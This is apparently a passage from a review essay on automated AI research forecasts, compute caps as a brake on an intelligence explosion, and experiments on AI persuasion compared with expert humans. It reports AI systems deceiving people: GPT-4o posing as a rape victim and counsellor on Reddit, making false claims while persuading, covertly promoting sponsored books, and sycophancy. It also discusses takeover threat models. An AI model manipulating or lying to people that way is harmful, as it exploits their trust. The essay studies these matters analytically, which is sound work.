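Faster research has not yet produced the danger that Bostrom described. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

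### Forecasts of the next step

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its expectations within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

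The forecasters consider two milestones that nearly match having one superhuman skill and having almost all of them. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. So they think going from one superhuman profession to nearly all of them could well take less than a year.

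Their methods gave dates for the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods draw on overlapping information, including METR's estimate, staff self-reports and Anthropic's account of how much research it has automated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the forecasts will be too early.

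Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces better AI. The labour part of the loop looks much stronger to him than it did before. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still weaken the loop later, even though it did not prevent the recent doubling. Some algorithms also help only in large training runs, which would slow an AI that couldn't get more compute, though Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that this effect is probably small.

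In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An AI that excelled at improving algorithms might therefore make its successors much better without a much larger training run. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the same AI would still depend on whoever owned the computers.

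This dependence gives people a way to stop the exchange. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify the disclosures, and use no more than 15% of it for capabilities research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover without further measures.

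Small training runs make such oversight harder. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user worried that Kaplan's figures undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because training a dangerous model might not require one. Another user replied that the figures cover only "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Anthropic now recommends that regulation start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

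### Is AI research one skill?

AI research takes several skills. Researchers think of ideas, write code, design experiments, prepare training data and judge which results are worth pursuing. Some of these can contribute much more to progress than others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Still, an AI that was superhuman only at designing models would have missed the larger source of improvement in these experiments.

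AI research is still narrower than general intelligence. An AI could in principle replace every researcher at a company and remain poor at diplomacy or laboratory biology, but nobody has built such a system. The models that speed up Anthropic's research are general-purpose, and they work with human researchers at a company that supplies the compute and sets the goals. The 2026 evidence therefore fits the view that an AI would gain other skills with human help better than the view that it would gain them on its own.

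It is also uncertain which other abilities AI research can produce. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica doubts how far it applies to messier work. A researcher can check a program by running it, but testing whether a model has become better at manipulating people requires human subjects or a very good simulation of them. Long-term strategy is even harder to test because the results may take months to appear. The evidence that AI research can quickly produce other abilities is therefore weakest for abilities such as social manipulation and strategizing, which would matter a great deal in a takeover.

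If an AI that was superhuman only at AI research built those abilities into its successor, the successor would have more than one superhuman skill. Any catastrophe it caused would come from a broadly capable AI, as in the standard argument about superintelligence. The first AI's skill at research would have been enough to start the process, provided that people kept supplying the computers.

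## How persuasive AI systems are, in experiments and outside them

Measuring an AI's skill at persuasion requires people for it to persuade, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at several universities have paid tens of thousands of people to talk to chatbots. Researchers now have good evidence about narrow persuasion, which the best AIs do better than any group of humans recruited for the studies. There is much less evidence about what AIs can persuade people to do outside experiments, and most of it is unimpressive.

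### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AIs with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data). The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured opinions and the fourth measured donations.

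In the opinion experiments, participants each rated a proposal for Britain, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how much more its participants favoured the proposal at the end than the control group did. The AIs were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed all of them to argue mainly with information, which had worked best in earlier research.

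| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers sought out strong opponents. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

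The random workers earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. Every other group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned an average bonus of £8 to £10 per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The canvassers had no such bonus, but they earned £140 an hour.

43 debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also open their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at that point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

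None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AIs' average effect of 13.9 percentage points. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

In typed conversations with strangers, the AIs were superhuman in the strict sense. But the setting did not suit the humans especially well, because debaters and canvassers usually speak to people and here they had to type. They also could not paste in prepared text or start writing while waiting for a reply. The researchers add that an AI's lead over human strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

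Older studies found no such lead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven experiments with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between AIs and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, though results varied widely between experiments. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Newer models and live conversation are the obvious explanations for why AIs have since pulled ahead, but seven experiments were too few to show which mattered.

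### Why the AIs won

In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AIs' messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a slowed-down AI to their second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words per message.

The AI models only tied with the coached debaters when held to this pace (estimated difference 0.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The same models did 4.2 percentage points better without the limits, so their lead came from how much they could write in the time available.

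Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets an AI supply more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed-down one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

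The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the humans seem to have been at least as persuasive per claim. Besides changing the facts the AI gave, slowing it down made participants enjoy talking to it less and feel less understood.

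An AI that wins by writing quickly does not need an unusual understanding of the person it is talking to. This fits how OpenAI's o3 behaved in the game Moore and colleagues designed, where it gave people a lot of information and asked them almost nothing. If the AI's lead comes from writing speed, it could be smaller in speech, because people talk much faster than the roughly 34 words a minute the debaters typed, and an AI speaking aloud could not deliver 294 words in a second. The AI would still have more facts available than any human, but the experiments did not include spoken conversation.

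Evidence that information persuades predates the contest with debaters. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and simply being as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. On average, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 percentage points.

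Personalization mattered much less than many people had feared. The researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, and also trained models on participants' age, gender, politics and other details. These methods added an average of 0.43 percentage points, and none added more than 1 point.

Training a model to persuade had a larger effect. The researchers trained a second AI to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the second AI predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Someone who wants a persuasive AI may therefore not need a leading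 company's best model.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims do not seem to be the reason for the greater persuasiveness, since telling another model to make up facts raised its share of inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. It seems more likely that models make more mistakes when they produce many claims.

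The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the best model, training and strategy they had tested would have an effect of 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. An effect of 26.5 points is large for a conversation of about ten minutes, but many of those people would still disagree afterwards.

### From opinions to actions

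A catastrophe would require people to act, and moving a slider on a screen is a poor substitute for that. The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts came closer to testing action. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years.

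Hackenburg and colleagues first reported that the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group's, while the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, and they described the AI as "nearly 3x" more effective. In a later version of the paper, they changed the figures to 21.3 and 6.6 pence and the description to "more than 3x". Both ratios are imprecise. In the first version, the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio could have been far from three. The AI's lead over the canvassers is much more certain. It was 10.8 pence in the first version, with a confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

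The sums are tiny, and the money was a bonus that people had only just received. Getting people to give away 20 pence more of a windfall does not show that an AI could persuade them to give away their savings.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AIs ask people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The studies had no human persuaders for comparison, but the researchers note that these effects match or exceed many from face-to-face canvassing.

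Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signatures. In the second study, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. Its effect on signatures was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the AI mix all the others.

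This limits what throughput can explain. The AIs changed opinions by supplying facts, but facts about an issue did not have the same advantage in getting people to act. The donation experiment also didn't include a slowed-down AI, so nobody knows whether speed explains the AI's lead over the canvassers there.

The AIs also got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. Turning agreement into action is valuable to a campaign, but it is much easier than getting people to act against their convictions, which none of these experiments tested.

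People often have no strong convictions about what to buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% did.

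Warning people and labelling the books as sponsored reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to hide the promotion made it less effective, at 40.7%, but also made the promotion hard to detect. Participants scored an average of 9.5% on a measure of how accurately they could pick out the promoted books.

The stakes were again low, since most participants took $1 when the researchers offered it in place of the book they had chosen. The experiment shows that an AI can steer a choice people hardly care about while they think it is helping them. It had no human bookseller to compare the AI with, so it cannot show that the AI's skill was superhuman.

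### Voters, and how long the effect lasts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Participants had a conversation of three to five rounds with an AI that supported one side.

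The AIs shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than Lin and colleagues would expect from traditional video advertisements. They mostly cited facts and evidence instead of using sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of what they cited was wrong, and in all three countries the AIs supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This shift was much smaller than the 13.9 percentage points in the contest with the debaters, probably in part because people have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies.

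Much of the persuasive effect wears off. In the election experiments, about a third of it remained after more than a month. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially, so this is a limit on what one conversation can do, whether the persuader is a human or an AI.

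### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that success in these experiments does not carry over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy superhuman persuasion, there should be signs of it by now. He first looked for these signs in the American midterm elections of November 2026.

He cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and counted at least $187 million in campaign spending on AI-generated advertisements. He says Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the Washington Post reported that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

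This is good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. Polls miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement also cannot answer questions the way a chatbot can. In the study of 19 models, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a written message by the same model.

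Campaigns have tried using chatbots to converse with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters anyway. The article is also the original source for a figure that Tadepalli considers telling. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

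Other campaigns give similar or somewhat higher figures:

- In the 2026 race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%.
- Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting company Vector Political, gave a reply rate of 5–10% in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). But he also said that the company's 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, which is about one for every hundred texts. The two statements could both be true if people received several texts each.

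A Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. Some of these campaigns were mainly trying to find out what voters wanted rather than persuade them. The low reply rates therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to start a conversation by text, and are very weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was once a voter answered.

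### What a low reply rate does to the average

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% of them reply. If the chatbot moves each of these 17,000 people by 14 pp, about as much as the AIs moved participants in the contest with the debaters, then

average shift = share who reply × shift among those who reply = 0.017 × 14 pp ≈ 0.24 pp

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- One campaign's reply rate is typical.
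- The people who reply are as open to persuasion as paid participants, and they talk to the chatbot for about as long.
- The text has no effect on the 98.3% who ignore it, not even annoyance, and those who reply do not influence anyone else.
- The people who reply would otherwise have had no persuasive conversation, like the control group in the experiments.
- The other side does not have a chatbot of its own, and the effect does not fade before it matters.

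Most of these assumptions are generous to the chatbot. The table shows the result of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin | 0.13 |
| 10% reply, the top of Santalucia's range | 1.4 |
| Only 15% of those who reply talk for long enough to shift | 0.04 |
| A month passes, and 40% of the effect remains | 0.10 |
| Human canvassers would have talked to the same people instead | 0.10 |
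| Each person who replies shifts by 3.9 points, as Trump voters did | 0.07 |

The result measures average agreement, not votes. A shift of 0.24 percentage points could change no votes or quite a few, depending on how many people were close to switching. It might decide a very close race, but nobody could detect it in an election where the polls were wrong by four points. The midterm results are therefore consistent both with chatbots that had no effect and with chatbots as persuasive as those in the laboratory.

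Greater skill in conversation would make little difference. Even if the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 100 points, from total opposition to total agreement, the average shift would be 1.7 percentage points. A larger average shift would require more people to reply.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The language model is only 25–52% cheaper overall, even though generating its messages costs almost nothing.

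### Deception and broad persuasion

Tadepalli also looked at influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT, because covert propagandists mostly don't have to think about their reputations as campaigns do. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Several operations that OpenAI has exposed since 2024 had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the five in the first report used models that are now more than two years old.

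One study is an exception to these failures. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose archived posts OpenAI used to test o1, and abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI's accounts changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, where paid evaluators rated arguments, GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile.

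GPT-4o persuaded people partly by lying. It posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch argues that this makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would lie too. But the lying also makes the comparison with humans harder to interpret. If most human users were honest about who they were, some of the AI's success came from lying, which any human could also do. People also go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

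Linch, who works with the research organisation Forethought, is mainly interested in broad persuasion, which includes founding ideologies and shaping what large groups take for granted. Linch's best guess is that AIs are currently somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at this kind of persuasion, well below the best humans.

Linch makes this guess mostly because AI persuasion and its results are less visible than Linch would expect if AIs were as good as professionals at broad persuasion. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments, which cover contrived tasks. Linch also thinks Hackenburg and colleagues overstate what can be concluded from people's gifts of a fraction of a pound.

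Such an impression could understate how well AI systems manipulate people, because successful manipulation is harder to notice than failed manipulation, and people persuaded by an anonymous account may never learn that an AI was behind it. Linch also concedes that experiments probably don't show everything the models can do, for practical and ethical reasons. Still, the available evidence shows superhuman skill only in narrow persuasion. AI systems have not been tested comparably on building trust over months or starting a movement. This distinction between narrow and broader persuasion also matters for Altman's prediction.

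Tadepalli attributes the gap to persuasion being easier in experiments. Participants have agreed to pay attention, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser or an unknown social media account has none of these advantages.

Outside the laboratory, however, people who ask an AI assistant for advice have already given it their attention, and often their trust, so a reply rate of 1.7% is irrelevant to the company that runs the assistant. The book buyers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues were likewise looking for something to read and used the chatbot because it was there to help. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out a related case, in which an AI controls a platform and manipulates the platform's recommendations.

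The experiments provide little evidence about what such an assistant could do over a year of daily use, because most participants talked to an AI once, or a few times about different subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

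## Whether persuasion becomes superhuman before general intelligence

In typed conversations, AI systems are now more persuasive than every group of humans that researchers have recruited, but there is little sign that they can start movements or win elections. Altman predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence." His prediction looks much more accurate for persuasion in conversation than for persuasion on the scale of a movement or an election.

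### What would make the prediction true

Part of Altman's prediction is true almost by definition. An AI that is superhuman at general intelligence far exceeds people at virtually everything, so persuasion could become superhuman later only if it were one of the rare exceptions. The same is true of mathematics and hacking. The substantive claim is that persuasion will become superhuman "well before" general intelligence does, but Altman did not say how long before. He thought this might lead to strange outcomes, so the gap should be long enough for superhuman persuasion to have consequences of its own. One year is a lenient minimum, and two years would fit his words better.

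The answer also depends on whom the AI has to beat. *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT could out-persuade its opponents in online debates when given basic personal information about them. The opponents were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, so the study showed that an AI could beat ordinary people, which is a much lower standard than beating the best human persuaders.

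The Decoder declared Altman right on different grounds. Its main evidence is harm to vulnerable users, including delusions that chatbots reinforced and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. These cases may support the second half of Altman's sentence, about strange outcomes, but they don't show superhuman skill. The article attributes the chatbots' influence to their constant availability and their habit of agreeing with the user, and agreeing with someone takes little skill. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman called chatbot psychosis "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing".

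Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sets a far higher standard for broad persuasion. The AI has to be meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. It would have to surpass people such as Bill Clinton at politics, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Sam Altman at corporate politics.

### Reasons to expect persuasion early

Language models learn from text, and a great deal of it consists of attempts to persuade, such as speeches, advertisements, sermons and forum arguments. Many of these include replies, so a model can also learn how people respond.

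An AI can also get more practice than any person. The professional canvassers who competed against AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. ChatGPT has a few hundred million a day, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper treats social knowledge as a skill like any other and predicts that AIs will get better at learning it from limited data. Because copies of an AI cost little, a developer could also try thousands of approaches at once and keep the ones that work.

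Ordinary conversations are a poor record of persuasion, though, because they show whether a person kept talking and seemed satisfied but seldom what the person did afterwards. A model that learns from them may get better at pleasing people than at changing their minds. GPT-4o may be an example. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reportedly knew the model was sycophantic but released it anyway because it did better on measures of engagement. Users who missed GPT-4o later took over OpenAI's question-and-answer session about GPT-5.1. Such attachment could lead to broad persuasion even if no developer had trained for it.

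Persuasion is also useful when it only partly succeeds, unlike a proof, which fails if it has one gap. A campaign gains from converting even a few more opponents, so small improvements are worth paying for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised paper on the contest with expert persuaders, reports results for people who began by opposing a proposal. After talking to an AI, 48% supported it, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

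### Reasons to expect it late

People have always recruited allies and talked their way out of trouble, and those who did it well probably left more descendants. Nothing comparable selected for the ability to prove theorems. The best human persuaders may therefore be much closer to the limit of what is possible than the best mathematicians are.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit on persuasion at the human level. It argues that exceptional people in every field surpass what others had thought possible, and that someone who had only met the inhabitants of one village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a good argument against a limit exactly at the level of the best humans, but it gives little indication of how long an AI would take to surpass them. The group also points out that life on the savannah did not reward people for accuracy in forecasting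 contests, but that point doesn't apply to persuasion, because survival may have depended on it.

Evolution should also have favoured people who were hard to fool, but this defence looked weak in the contest with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But the participants had little to lose by being wrong about British policy, and people may check claims more carefully when their own money or safety is at stake.

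Another obstacle is that success at broad persuasion is slow and hard to measure. A researcher can measure narrow persuasion in fifteen minutes by asking people their opinion before and after a conversation. Measuring lasting change takes months, and in the contest with experts, most of the effect had faded by then. A movement might take years to succeed or fail, and researchers couldn't tell from a single success how much was luck. Developers can therefore train an AI on narrow persuasion much more easily than on broad persuasion.

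People who notice a manipulative trick can also warn each other, so a method might stop working soon after an AI learned it, whereas a flaw in a program remains until someone fixes it. So far, there is little evidence of such a defence against AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Mathematics as a comparison

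Some people who expected superhuman persuasion to come late predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before then, because computers can check the answers. In autumn 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

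Narrow persuasion came first by date. Most of the conversations in which AIs beat the elite debaters took place around November 2025, before that wave of solutions. But AIs' lead over humans is far larger in mathematics, where they solved problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve, sometimes for decades. In persuasion, they beat a few dozen debaters in conversations of about 14 minutes, and lost their lead when they had to write at human speed. A comparable feat in persuasion might be to persuade two governments to accept a peace settlement that diplomats had failed to reach for a generation.

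Both results are consistent with AI becoming superhuman first at tasks that can be scored quickly and easily. A proof checker can score mathematics and a survey question can score narrow persuasion, but broad persuasion has no comparable test. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, so the apparent gap could also be partly due to poorer measurement of persuasion.

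AI's progress in mathematics makes persuasion look less special, though it doesn't make Altman wrong, since he did not mention mathematics. The models that out-argued the debaters were general-purpose systems such as Claude Opus 4.1, which people also use for programming and research. The single-skill claim is about an AI that is superhuman at persuasion and mediocre at everything else, but Altman's prediction can come true in general-purpose systems without anyone building an AI like that.

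### The opposite prediction

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would barely surpass people at persuasion. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations let AI get far ahead. They argue that in many other tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, chance causes errors that no amount of skill can remove, and people are already close to the best achievable performance.

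The prediction has several conditions:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans".
- The comparison is with "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They wrote this about forecasting, then made "the same prediction" for persuasion.
- The task is "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".
- They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as "limited patience" in persuasion.

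Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised self-interest because they thought existing tests had ignored it. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor discounted this because people often give to charity voluntarily.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, calls both predictions "baseless claims" and says events are already proving them false. For persuasion, it cites the GPT-4 debate study, suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a Replika chatbot. None of this evidence meets the conditions. The human debaters were not trained, and nobody in the debates had to act against their own interests. In the other cases, it is uncertain what the chatbots contributed, and there is no comparison with trained humans,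 who have also talked people into such acts.

The contest with expert persuaders is much better evidence, because the humans were trained and the AIs beat them by a meaningful margin. But it still doesn't test the prediction. Changing one's mind about the state pension requires no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a donation test with a bonus 20 times as large. The debaters also had no team or tools during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. A proper test would ask AIs and trained humans to talk people into harming their own interests, but an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve one with serious stakes. The prediction remains unrefuted mainly because nobody has tested it. It also has no deadline, so evidence could refute it but never confirm it.

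The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas. But in typed persuasion, speed gave the AIs nearly all of their lead, so people typing alone were evidently not close to the limit of what a conversation could achieve. The prediction allows for minor human weaknesses, but if slow typing counted as one of them, the prediction would rule out very little.

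Forecasting is a useful test of the same reasoning because forecasts are easy to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes one comparison in which AI, by May 2026, was approaching the combined forecast of users of the forecasting website Metaculus but was still far behind the site's professional forecasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm with a stake in human forecasting, objects that AIs may be copying, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to become only slightly superhuman, because so much of what people want to predict is close to a coin flip. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be correct that the gap between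 AI and humans is small, even if they are wrong about which is better.

They later explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not any specific impact. On that view, the thesis could still hold if the prediction about persuasion failed, but their optimism about control would be harder to justify. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people would find it much easier to keep control of AI if it is not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

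### Altman's score in December 2026

Superhuman general intelligence has not arrived, even according to the AI Futures Project's forecasters. The gap Altman predicted between superhuman persuasion and superhuman general intelligence is therefore still growing, and its length depends on what counts as superhuman persuasion.

| Standard for superhuman persuasion | When AI met it | Interval so far |
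|---|---|---|
| Beats ordinary people in online debates | By July 2025 | At least 17 months |
| Beats elite debaters in typed conversation | About November 2025 | About 13 months |
| Beats professional canvassers at raising small donations | About May 2026 | About 7 months |
| Beats the best humans at broad persuasion | Not yet | None |

Superhuman persuasion here requires more than beating ordinary people. If the standard is beating elite debaters in typed conversation, Altman's prediction that persuasion would become superhuman before general intelligence has held by at least one year. It will hold by at least two if superhuman general intelligence does not arrive before about November 2027. This conclusion is provisional, because Hackenburg and colleagues allow that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and Linch places AI somewhere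 between professionals and the best humans even in laboratory settings.

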